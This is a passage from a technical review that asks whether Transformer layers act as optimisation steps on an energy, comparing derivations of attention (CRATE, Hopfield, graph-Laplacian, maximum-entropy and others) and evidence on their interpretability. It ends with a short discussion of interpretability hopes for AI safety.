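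Some theorems allow small departures from the ideal case. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) defines an energy for several heads, each with a symmetric score matrix that also serves as its value matrix. The total energy still falls if the value matrices differ slightly from the score matrices. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) allows asymmetric scores if the initial tokens meet certain conditions, but its value matrices must stay symmetric. It isn't clear that trained models meet either paper's conditions. Saponati and colleagues found weaker symmetry in text generators, and the score and value products have opposite signs in pretrained image models. Opposite signs can still give a gradient flow, as in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025), which covers the case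 where the value matrix is exactly minus the score matrix, but that flow follows a different energy.

Some derivations remove the symmetry by assumption at the end. *p-Laplacian Transformer* (2023) derives attention with identical queries and keys from a gradient flow, then introduces separate queries to reach the standard formula. The gradient derivation does not cover that last step.

### Four obstacles to an energy for the whole layer

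In 2022, Yang and colleagues looked for a single energy function whose optimisation steps would correspond to a full encoder layer. They named four obstacles and partly overcame three.

| Obstacle | Their approach | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens interact through a softmax | An energy based on distances between tokens | No value matrix; the usual softmax only if all tokens have the same length |
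| Attention and the feed-forward block do different things | Alternating steps on two energies | No guaranteed descent near the optimum |
| The ReLU | A proximal step | The token vectors themselves must be non-negative |
| Asymmetric matrices | Left open | Symmetric weights throughout |

For the first obstacle, they use the energy

$$E_1 = -\sum_{i<j}e^{-\frac12\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2} + \frac12\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2,$$

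which is low when tokens are close to each other and to the origin. The exponential is a concave function of the squared distance once it has its minus sign, so a straight line bounds it from above. This gives a quadratic bound on the energy, in which each pair of tokens has a fixed weight $\gamma_{ij} = e^{-\frac12\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}$. A gradient step on the bound, with step size $1/\sum_j\gamma_{ij}$ for token $i$, moves the token to

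$$\frac{\sum_j\gamma_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j\gamma_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_j b_je^{x_i^\top x_j}x_j}{\sum_j b_je^{x_i^\top x_j}}, \qquad b_j = e^{-\frac12\lVert x_j\rVert^2}.$$

If all tokens have the same length, the factors $b_j$ cancel and the result is softmax attention. The step never raises $E_1$, because the curvature after preconditioning is always below 2. The proof gives this curvature as always 1, but it is about 1.5 for two nearly identical tokens. A smaller step keeps part of the old token, like the shrunken skip connection in CRATE's derivation.

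To add learned weights, Yang and colleagues replace $x$ by $Wx$ for an invertible matrix $W$. The scores become $x_i^\top W^\top Wx_j$, which are symmetric, and $W$ cancels from the output. In the original coordinates this is another preconditioned step, so the value matrix can be the identity even though the score matrix is $W^\top W$. Both terms of the energy are lowest when every token is zero, so an ideal optimiser would erase its input. In their trained models, Yang and colleagues therefore penalised distance from the input tokens instead of distance from the origin.

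The second obstacle is that a step that lowers one energy can raise another. Suppose attention lowers $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, the feed-forward block lowers $g(x) = \tfrac12(x+1)^2$, and they take turns making gradient steps of size 0.5. Starting from $x = 5$, the total $f + g$, measured after both blocks have stepped, goes from 26 to 2 and then to 1, its minimum. It then rises and settles at 1.11, because each block still moves $x$ towards its own minimum. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this: with suitably small steps, the combined energy falls except in a region around the optimum, and that region shrinks with the step sizes. They also fit layer normalisation into this scheme. For example, rescaling a vector $u$ to length one is a gradient step on $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert$.

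They also measured the energy in 12-layer models on two collections of film-review sentences, averaging it over 200 test examples. The energy fell from layer to layer both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. These models had the symmetric weights that the derivation requires, so the result supports the claim that a model built from an energy can lower it, but doesn't show whether ordinary Transformers do.

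### Different weights in every layer

An optimisation algorithm normally repeats the same step on the same objective. *NRGPT* (2025), an energy-based alternative to GPT, accordingly applies a single module repeatedly. Standard Transformers have different weights in every layer, so each layer can at best be a step on its own objective.

Even if each layer is a gradient step on some function, the layers together may not be a gradient step on any single function. Suppose one layer reflects a two-dimensional token across the horizontal axis, taking $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, -x_2)$, and the next swaps the two coordinates. Both layers have symmetric matrices, so each is a gradient step on some quadratic function. Together they take $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, a quarter turn, which is not a gradient step on any function.

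Yang and colleagues reply that a model with shared weights can simulate a finite stack of different layers, even asymmetric ones. For example, a plain network whose layers multiply by matrices $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and apply a ReLU can be simulated using one large symmetric matrix $M$. This matrix acts on a long vector $y$ with one block for the input and one for each layer's output. Within $M$, $W_t$ maps block $t$ to block $t+1$, and $W_t^\top$ maps block $t+1$ back to block $t$. The vector starts with the input in the first block and zeros elsewhere. After $t$ rounds of multiplying by $M$ and applying a ReLU, block $t+1$ holds exactly the output of layer $t$, because the later blocks were still zero and added nothing to it.

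Each round has the form of a proximal gradient step on $\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2 - \tfrac12y^\top My$, with $y$ constrained to be non-negative. So every network of this kind is an unrolled optimisation algorithm, whatever it was trained to do. If $M$ is small enough for the usual descent guarantee, the minimum is at $y = 0$, and the network gives a non-zero answer only because the iteration stops before reaching it. An objective obtained this way doesn't explain the network's behaviour.

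Some indirect evidence suggests that neighbouring layers don't take repeated steps on a shared energy. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured the Jacobians of individual layers in trained language models. The most important directions in one layer aligned with those of the next at close to chance level, except in the middle layers of OLMo, an open language model, where alignment peaked at 3.8 times the baseline. Steps on one smooth energy would tend to stretch and shrink similar directions in neighbouring layers, unless the tokens moved far between them.

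### Separate matrices from maximum entropy

Separately learned matrices can also come from a principle that doesn't involve moving tokens downhill. In October 2026, Giacomo Greco derived an attention head of this kind in *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws*. Greco starts from a model of language with no structure, in which a sentence is a random number of independent points drawn uniformly from a sphere. Greco then looks for the distribution over sentences that is closest to this model, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, while matching an average measured on real sentences.

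The result depends on which quantity is averaged. If it is a sum over pairs of tokens, each token influences another by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest, so tokens don't compete for attention. Greco introduces competition through Luce's choice axiom, from the theory of decision-making. Here the axiom requires that the odds of a token attending to one token rather than another depend only on those three tokens. The probability that token $x$ attends to token $y$ must then be proportional to $e^{h(x,y)}$ for some function $h$. Keeping only the simplest term of $h$ that relates the two tokens gives $h(x,y) = x^\top By$, which is softmax attention with $B = Q^\top K$.

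The quantity to average is the matrix of products between each token's coordinates and those of the attention average it receives. Matching this matrix takes one Lagrange multiplier per entry, and the multipliers together form a value matrix $V$ that need not be related to $B$.

For ordered text, Greco adds a causal mask and pairs what each token reads with the token that follows it. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, the last token $y$ then has a density proportional to

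$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\,y^\top m\Big), \qquad m = V\sum_{j\le n-1}a_{n-1,j}\,x_j.$$

The gradient of the log-density with respect to $y$ is $m/(n-1)$, projected onto the sphere. Since $m$ is the output of a masked attention head with untied matrices, the correspondence is exact.

The last step of this derivation would work for any network, because the gradient of $y^\top m$ with respect to $y$ is $m$, whatever produced $m$. It also allows asymmetry, since $m$ doesn't depend on $y$. The result therefore depends on the earlier choices, which already put attention into the quantity being matched. Greco shows that if the model instead matches the average logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum, the same method makes $V$ a multiple of $B$. A standard Transformer also has nothing like the factor $1/(n-1)$, which makes predictions vaguer in longer sentences for a given $m$.

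Greco's account of the rest of the layer is heuristic. Langevin dynamics can sample $y$ by taking small gradient steps and adding random noise. Each step looks like a residual attention block followed by normalisation, with noise where a Transformer has its feed-forward block. Greco suggests that the noise and the feed-forward block play the same role, based on results for feed-forward blocks with random weights, but acknowledges that trained weights are not random. Greco also doesn't explain depth, since the sampler computes $m$ once from a fixed context, whereas a Transformer updates all its tokens in every layer. The derivation therefore gives a reason for separate matrices within one head, but no objective for the whole stack of layers.

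### Does the task loss fall from layer to layer?

The third premise concerns behaviour, and the most direct test of it on ordinary models uses the task loss. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attached the same linear classifier to the output of every layer to get a loss $f_l$ at each layer $l$. This loss spiked at layer 19 of RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning.

The constraint they then added to training is $f_l \le (1-\alpha)f_{l-1}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction by which each layer must reduce the average loss. With $\alpha = 0.2$, 24 layers would reduce the loss to about 0.5% of its starting value. Training minimises

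$$f_L + \sum_l\lambda_l\big(f_l - (1-\alpha)f_{l-1}\big),$$

where $L$ is the last layer and each $\lambda_l \ge 0$ is a penalty weight. After every update of the network's weights, a second update raises $\lambda_l$ if layer $l$ violates its constraint and lowers it otherwise. The first layer has to beat a fixed reference value, so the model can't satisfy the constraints by starting from an artificially high loss.

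The constraint trains the model to reduce its loss from layer to layer, but it holds only on average. On individual film reviews, the loss of a constrained RoBERTa with $\alpha = 0.2$ fell at only 70.8% of the steps between layers, and the median ratio between successive losses was 0.82.

To test robustness, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors. The table shows how the constraint changed accuracy, averaged over test noise levels. The ranges cover six training noise levels.

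| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +2.7% to +8.8% | −0.8% to +3.4% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller language model | −1.6% to +3.2% | −1.1% to +2.1% |
| The energy-based model of Yang and colleagues | −0.4% to +0.7% | −0.1% to +1.0% |

Stricter constraints helped more. With noise at 1.65 times the natural spread of the token vectors, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews was 65% when the loss had to stay level and over 75% when each layer had to halve it. The constraints lowered accuracy on clean text by less than 0.3 points. The constrained RoBERTa was also more robust to random typing errors and missing words.

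The effect carried over to a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-5, used as the judge, rated the constrained version's answers better in 50% of cases without noise and in 70% with heavy noise. Results on video denoising were less consistent. In the main comparison, the constrained models did better in five of nine cases, about equally well in three and slightly worse in one. Some other runs failed to satisfy the constraints and produced very large errors.

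These results show that descent on the task loss is possible and may be useful. They don't establish that descent causes the robustness, because the constraints also give every layer its own training signal, and Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues don't compare the constraints with a plain penalty on the loss at every layer.

The spike in RoBERTa is also weaker evidence against the optimisation reading than it looks, because without the constraints, training fits the classifier only to the last layer. A middle layer may contain the right information in different coordinates, and the classifier's loss would then be high at that layer.

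More fundamentally, the task loss is not the energy used to derive a layer, so RoBERTa's curve shows only whether each layer improves the model's answer. The loss can rise while the energy falls. In the earlier example with a single number $x$ and a sparse penalty, the objective falls at every layer as $x$ rises towards 0.7. If the task were to output 0.5, the squared error would fall until the second layer, where $x$ is 0.525, and then rise. DUST, a video model derived from an energy, also did not lower its reconstruction error steadily from layer to layer under ordinary training.

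Published work from 2025 and 2026 measures the symmetry of ordinary Transformers' weights and the Jacobians of their layers, but no study seems to have tracked a coding rate or an attention energy, chosen in advance, through a trained standard Transformer. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. The overall rate $R(X)$ can be computed from just the tokens and a permitted error, but CRATE's within-subspace rate also requires a subspace for each head. In a standard head, the query, key and value matrices each give a candidate subspace, and the three may produce different rates.

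## What the derivations explain about attention

CRATE explains attention as compression, and Wu and Tu's Probabilistic Transformer explains it as inference about word dependencies. Other researchers have derived attention from memory retrieval, the statistics of exponential families, dimensionality reduction and inference about graphs. Since so many objectives lead to much the same formula, deriving attention from one of them is weak evidence for that explanation.

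### Rival derivations

The derivations are easiest to compare for a single head whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The score between two tokens is then $x_i^\top x_j$, and the head computes the weighted average $\bar x_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) treats this as memory retrieval. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, given a damaged pattern, moves towards the stored one that it most resembles. Here the token $x_i$ is the damaged pattern, the tokens $x_j$ are the stored ones, and the energy to minimise is

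$$-\log\sum_j e^{x_i^\top x_j} + \tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2.$$

With the stored patterns fixed, the gradient is $x_i - \bar x_i$, so a full step replaces the token with $\bar x_i$. If one stored pattern scores far above the rest, $\bar x_i$ nearly equals that pattern.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (Shim, 2022) keeps the logarithm and drops the squared length. Dividing by the sum inside the logarithm makes the attention weights add up to one, so statisticians call the logarithm of that sum the log-normaliser. Its gradient is $\bar x_i$, so attention with a residual connection, $x_i + \bar x_i$, is a step that increases the log-normaliser. Such steps tend to push tokens outwards, and layer normalisation pulls them back in. The Energy Transformer of Hoover and colleagues sums the same logarithm over all tokens, so its update also contains messages in the reverse direction.

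Ravuri and Lawrence (2025), in *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*, start from a method that represents data in fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. They treat the attention matrix $A$ as a graph of neighbours, with the graph Laplacian $L = I - A$, and minimise

$$\mathrm{tr}(LX^\top X) - \log\det(X^\top X + \beta I),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. If all tokens have the same length, the first term is half the sum of $a_{ij}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$, so it is low when tokens are close to the tokens they attend to. The second term keeps the tokens from collapsing, as $R(X)$ does in CRATE's objective. Ravuri and Lawrence hold $A$ fixed during each step. They give the gradient of the first term as if $A$ were symmetric, which leaves out the reverse messages that the Energy Transformer keeps.

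Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, need no descent at all. They assume that an unknown edge connects token $i$ to one of the tokens. Every edge is equally likely beforehand, and the edge to token $j$ has the compatibility factor $e^{(Qx_i)^\top(Kx_j)}$. Bayes' rule then gives the softmax as the probability of each edge. If the edge to $j$ contributes $Vx_j$, the head's output is the expected contribution. The edge plays the same role as the parent variable in the Probabilistic Transformer, but nothing ties the value matrix to the scores. (The maximum-entropy derivation also leaves the value matrix free.)

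### Why the formula can't decide between them

The next table gives the update for the simple head under four of these accounts.

| Account | New value of $x_i$ |
|---|---|
| Memory retrieval, step size $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)x_i + \eta\bar x_i$ |
| Log-normaliser, step size $\eta$ | $x_i + \eta\bar x_i$ |
| Graph Laplacian, step size $\eta$ | $(1-2\eta)x_i + 2\eta\bar x_i$ |
| CRATE as derived, with $U = I$ | $(1-\kappa\gamma)x_i + \kappa\gamma^2\bar x_i$ |

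For small enough steps, every row is a positive multiple of $x_i + c\,\bar x_i$ for some positive $c$. Suppose a token is at $(1, 0)$ and its attention average is $(0.2, 0.6)$. Half a step of memory retrieval gives $(0.6, 0.3)$, and a full step on the log-normaliser gives $(1.2, 0.6)$, which is twice the first result. In the original Transformer, layer normalisation comes straight after this addition and removes the difference in length. The token approaches a stored memory in the first account and moves outwards in the second, but the next block gets the same input in both.

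Covering more of the layer would be a better reason to prefer one account. Shim concedes that both the log-normaliser account and the Hopfield account start by leaving out the weight matrices, which are all that attention learns. If each head's matrices distort space differently, a layer with several heads adds up gradient steps from different spaces, which Shim calls incoherent. The feed-forward block fits neither account. The Hopfield account can accommodate separate query and key matrices by first mapping queries and stored patterns into a common space, but the value matrix multiplies the result only after the energy step is complete. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) therefore limits the exact match to a single head with identity projections.

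Ravuri and Lawrence also restrict their derivation to one head with simple diagonal weights, and they leave out the ReLU. To get a feed-forward block, they approximate the gradient of the log-determinant, the term that should prevent collapse, by a multiple of the token. But layer normalisation follows that block and removes the multiple, so the block as derived has no effect on the tokens. They also give the step the wrong sign, which is harmless for the same reason. In a demonstration with weights set by hand, eight blocks gathered images of handwritten digits into clusters by digit, and adding more blocks made the clusters collapse until they were extremely tight.

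Singh and Buckley's account covers all the learned matrices of a head, but it rules out very little because it fits any list of positive weights that add up to one. The same is true of the lemma behind the entropic Frank-Wolfe step.

### Testing a prediction

An account gains more support if it predicts something that wasn't built into it. Shim proposes checking whether the query-key product of trained heads approximates a matrix based on the covariance of the tokens, which would be symmetric. Saponati and colleagues found only weak symmetry in text generators, which counts against this idea, at least for those models.

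Singh and Buckley use their account to design new kinds of attention. One replaces $A$ with $A + A^2$, which lets information travel along two edges in a single layer. They tested it on artificial data in which the answer depended on two tokens linked in a chain. One layer of the new attention performed almost as well as two ordinary layers, while one ordinary layer failed. Since they designed the task to need two steps, this is evidence that the design works as intended, but not that ordinary attention infers edges.

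Ravuri and Lawrence's update multiplies the tokens by $A - I$, whereas a standard layer uses $A$. If their account is right, subtracting the identity should improve ordinary models. When they trained a small language model on Shakespeare several times with this change, the validation loss was lower. A small image model trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels also became more accurate, though its accuracy of around 26% was well short of the 40% reached in an earlier benchmark. In a GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters, the training loss fell slightly faster with the change, in one run of each version.

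These results are encouraging for the modification, but they give little reason to prefer the graph Laplacian account over most of the other accounts. The updates derived from memory retrieval and in CRATE also subtract a share of the old token, so those accounts predict much the same results, and only the log-normaliser account does not.

In a trained model, replacing $A$ with $A - I$ may also fail to do what the derivation requires. The head's output becomes $OV(\bar x_i - x_i)$, which pulls a token towards its average only if $OV$ acts roughly like multiplication by a positive number. Trockman and Kolter found that this product tends to have a negative diagonal in pretrained image Transformers, where the same change would push the token away from its average. A more mundane explanation may be that, with $A - I$, a head that attends only to its own token outputs zero, so it can easily add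 nothing when an update wouldn't help. Nobody seems to have tested this against the Laplacian account.

### Object outlines in attention maps

CRATE's designers defend their derivation differently, arguing that models built from a stated objective are easier to interpret. Their best-known evidence comes from image models. Earlier work had found that a vision Transformer's attention maps outline the objects in a picture when the model is trained without labels, using a method called DINO, but not when it is trained to classify images. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) reports that CRATE's maps do outline objects after ordinary classification training.

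They trained CRATE and ViT in the same way, for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21K. For each head in a layer near the output, they mapped the classification token's attention to each image patch and kept the top 60% of patches as a mask. They scored the masks on 1,449 images from the PASCAL VOC benchmark, dividing the area shared by the mask and the true object by the total area the two cover.

| Model | Training | Small | Base |
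|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ViT | Labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT | DINO, no labels | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE is clearly ahead of the ViT trained with labels, but its lead falls from 9.8 points at the Small size to 4.4 at the Base size. The scores are hard to interpret on their own. If a mask covers 60% of the patches and the object covers 25% of all patches, the highest possible score is 42, and a random mask would score about 21. The scoring also uses the true outline to pick the best-matching head for each object, so it measures whether some head outlines the object. Someone without the true outline would still have to find that head.

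A second test used the token vectors to detect objects in 5,000 photographs without further training. CRATE-Base had an average precision of 1.3 out of 100, compared with 0.4 for the ViT trained with labels and 2.5 for the one trained with DINO. The order is the same as before, but all three are very poor detectors.

The most informative experiment, on the Small models, replaced the ViT's blocks with CRATE's, separately and together. CRATE's attention block alone raised the ViT's score from 14.1 to 22.0, the ISTA block alone raised it to 18.4, and both together raised it to 23.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the attention block, which differs mainly in using one matrix as query, key and value.

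Sharing the matrix would help because it ties attention to similarity. In CRATE, the classification token attends most to patches whose vectors point in a similar direction to its own within the head's subspace, so the attention map shows which patches are similar to it. With separate query and key matrices, a token can attend to patches that are nothing like it. CRATE's derivation yields the shared matrix by exact algebra. But an ordinary Transformer with its three matrices tied would have the same property without being derived from compression, and the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing the matrix from the effect of the compression objective.

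### Neurons in language models

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* tests whether CRATE's neurons are easier to explain than GPT-2's. It compares models with 1 to 12 layers, trained on 100 to 160 billion tokens of text. A neuron is a hidden unit of the feed-forward block in GPT-2, and in CRATE it is an entry of the sparse code, which is four times as wide as the token vector.

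To score a neuron, one language model reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "dates". A second model uses only the explanation to predict the activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The table shows averages over neurons and layers, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second, for three ways of choosing the passages.

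| Layers | Strongest and random passages | Random passages only | Very short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 and 8.8 | 4.8 and 8.9 | 10.1 and 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 and 4.2 | 7.0 and 2.0 | 11.4 and 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 and 3.6 | 8.4 and 1.4 | 11.2 and 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 and 5.4 | 6.4 and 3.1 | 10.4 and 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 and 6.3 | 5.1 and 2.7 | 8.9 and 8.7 |

CRATE scores worse than the baseline with one layer and better with two or more. At 12 layers, it has a clear lead only on random passages, where a good score requires a neuron to stay inactive on irrelevant text. The headline 103% improvement comes from the six-layer models on that measure, where CRATE scores 6.4 and the baseline 3.1. All the scores are low, since a perfect explanation would score 100.

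CRATE's advantage also depends on the model that predicts the activations. The main results use a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When an appendix repeats the first measure with the 70-billion-parameter version, CRATE's lead falls from 4.6 points to 1.6 with three layers and almost disappears with two, but it persists with six. So part of the gap in the two- and three-layer models may come from explanations that the smaller Llama model couldn't use.

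The researchers considered whether CRATE's neurons are more interpretable because it predicts text less well than GPT-2, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.11 for the three-layer models. A half-trained CRATE counts against this, since it had a higher loss than the finished one but less interpretable neurons. Size doesn't explain the lead either, since the 12-layer CRATE scored higher on all three measures than the six-layer GPT-2, and both have about 81 million parameters.

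It is less clear that sparse coding is the reason. CRATE's codes were denser than GPT-2's hidden units, meaning more of their entries were active. The researchers reply that GPT-2 adds its hidden units' output to a residual stream that isn't sparse, whereas CRATE's code is the representation itself. But this version of CRATE, like CRATE-α, doesn't pass the code itself to the next layer, so its tokens aren't sparse either.

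A common alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a finished model's activations as a longer and much sparser code. GPT-2 with an autoencoder scored higher than CRATE on very short passages, but lower on the other measure, with long passages and strong activations. Adding an autoencoder to a one-layer CRATE raised its score on short passages from 10.1 to 17.9, so an autoencoder can still improve considerably on CRATE's built-in code. The built-in code has the advantage that one can change its entries directly, without the error an autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs the activations, though this is also true of GPT-2's hidden units.

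### Dependencies that few linguists would draw

The Probabilistic Transformer should be the easiest of these models to interpret, because each attention weight is an estimated probability that one word is the parent of another. Wu and Tu used a model trained to predict masked words to identify the most probable parent of each word in a test sentence, for all 16 channels.

Some of the inferred links made sense, such as the one between "she" and "said", but most did not match the relations that linguists use. Wu and Tu describe the inferred structures as "only partially consistent with human intuition". They illustrate this with a single sentence and don't score the links against a hand-annotated collection. The mismatch isn't surprising, since the training task rewards any dependency that helps the model guess missing words, whether or not linguists use it.

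### What a block is for and what a head has learned

In all three cases, the derivation gives the purpose of a block, but training determines what a particular head or neuron responds to. Principal component analysis has the same limitation. It has an explicit objective, to find the directions in which data vary most, but one still has to look at the data to find out whether the first direction stands for age, income or something with no name.

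According to CRATE's derivation, an attention head compares tokens within a subspace and moves similar ones together. Yu and colleagues looked through the heads of a trained image model on a picture of a horse, picked four that seemed meaningful, and found that they responded to legs, bodies, faces and ears in other animals too. Sparse rate reduction does not specify which body parts a head should respond to, so they identified these roles by inspection, as one would with an ordinary Transformer. Researchers studying CRATE's neurons likewise used a scoring method developed for standard language models.

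Knowing the purpose can still save work. A researcher who wants to see what a CRATE head compares has only one subspace to examine, instead of separate ones for queries and keys. In a model built from a CRF, knowing the purpose also helps show where to make a change, as when Xiong and colleagues added factors to ST-PT. These benefits depend on the purpose being right, and Hu and colleagues found that CRATE's attention step can raise the rate it should lower, so even this part of the interpretation needs checking in a trained model.

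### Hopes for AI safety

The longer CRATE paper led some people concerned about AI safety to think that, if a trained network carries out a known algorithm on a known objective, researchers might be able to analyse its behaviour mathematically and perhaps prove some of the premises of safety arguments. They also expected sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions to be easier to find and change. If standard Transformers turned out to approximate the same optimisation, some of these benefits might extend to them.

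Others found the idea promising but noted that the paper contained few measurements of interpretability, mainly from image models. They thought a convincing test would need a language model with at least 7 billion parameters, which is expensive to train. The later study of neurons measured interpretability in language models, but its largest CRATE had 81 million parameters.

A more basic problem is that the objective describes the tokens, not the model's behaviour. Swapping the rows for "cat" and "dog" in a classifier's output matrix makes the model label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but leaves every token, coding rate and count of non-zero entries unchanged. A proof that the layers optimise sparse rate reduction would therefore hold for both versions. Any guarantee about behaviour would need facts about what the subspaces and the output matrix have learned, which depends on the task loss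 and the training data.

One difficulty for the hope about features is that the nearly orthogonal subspaces CRATE is designed to produce have room for only about as many independent directions as a token has dimensions. Many interpretability researchers suspect that language models represent far more features than that by letting them overlap, which is also how they usually explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

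The results do not carry over directly to standard Transformers. Wu and Tu hoped that their model would help researchers analyse how Transformers handle syntax, but they warned against using it directly to interpret or modify one. For example, someone who took their derivation as a description of standard attention would expect to be able to tie the key and value matrices without loss, but Wu and Tu specifically caution about that change.
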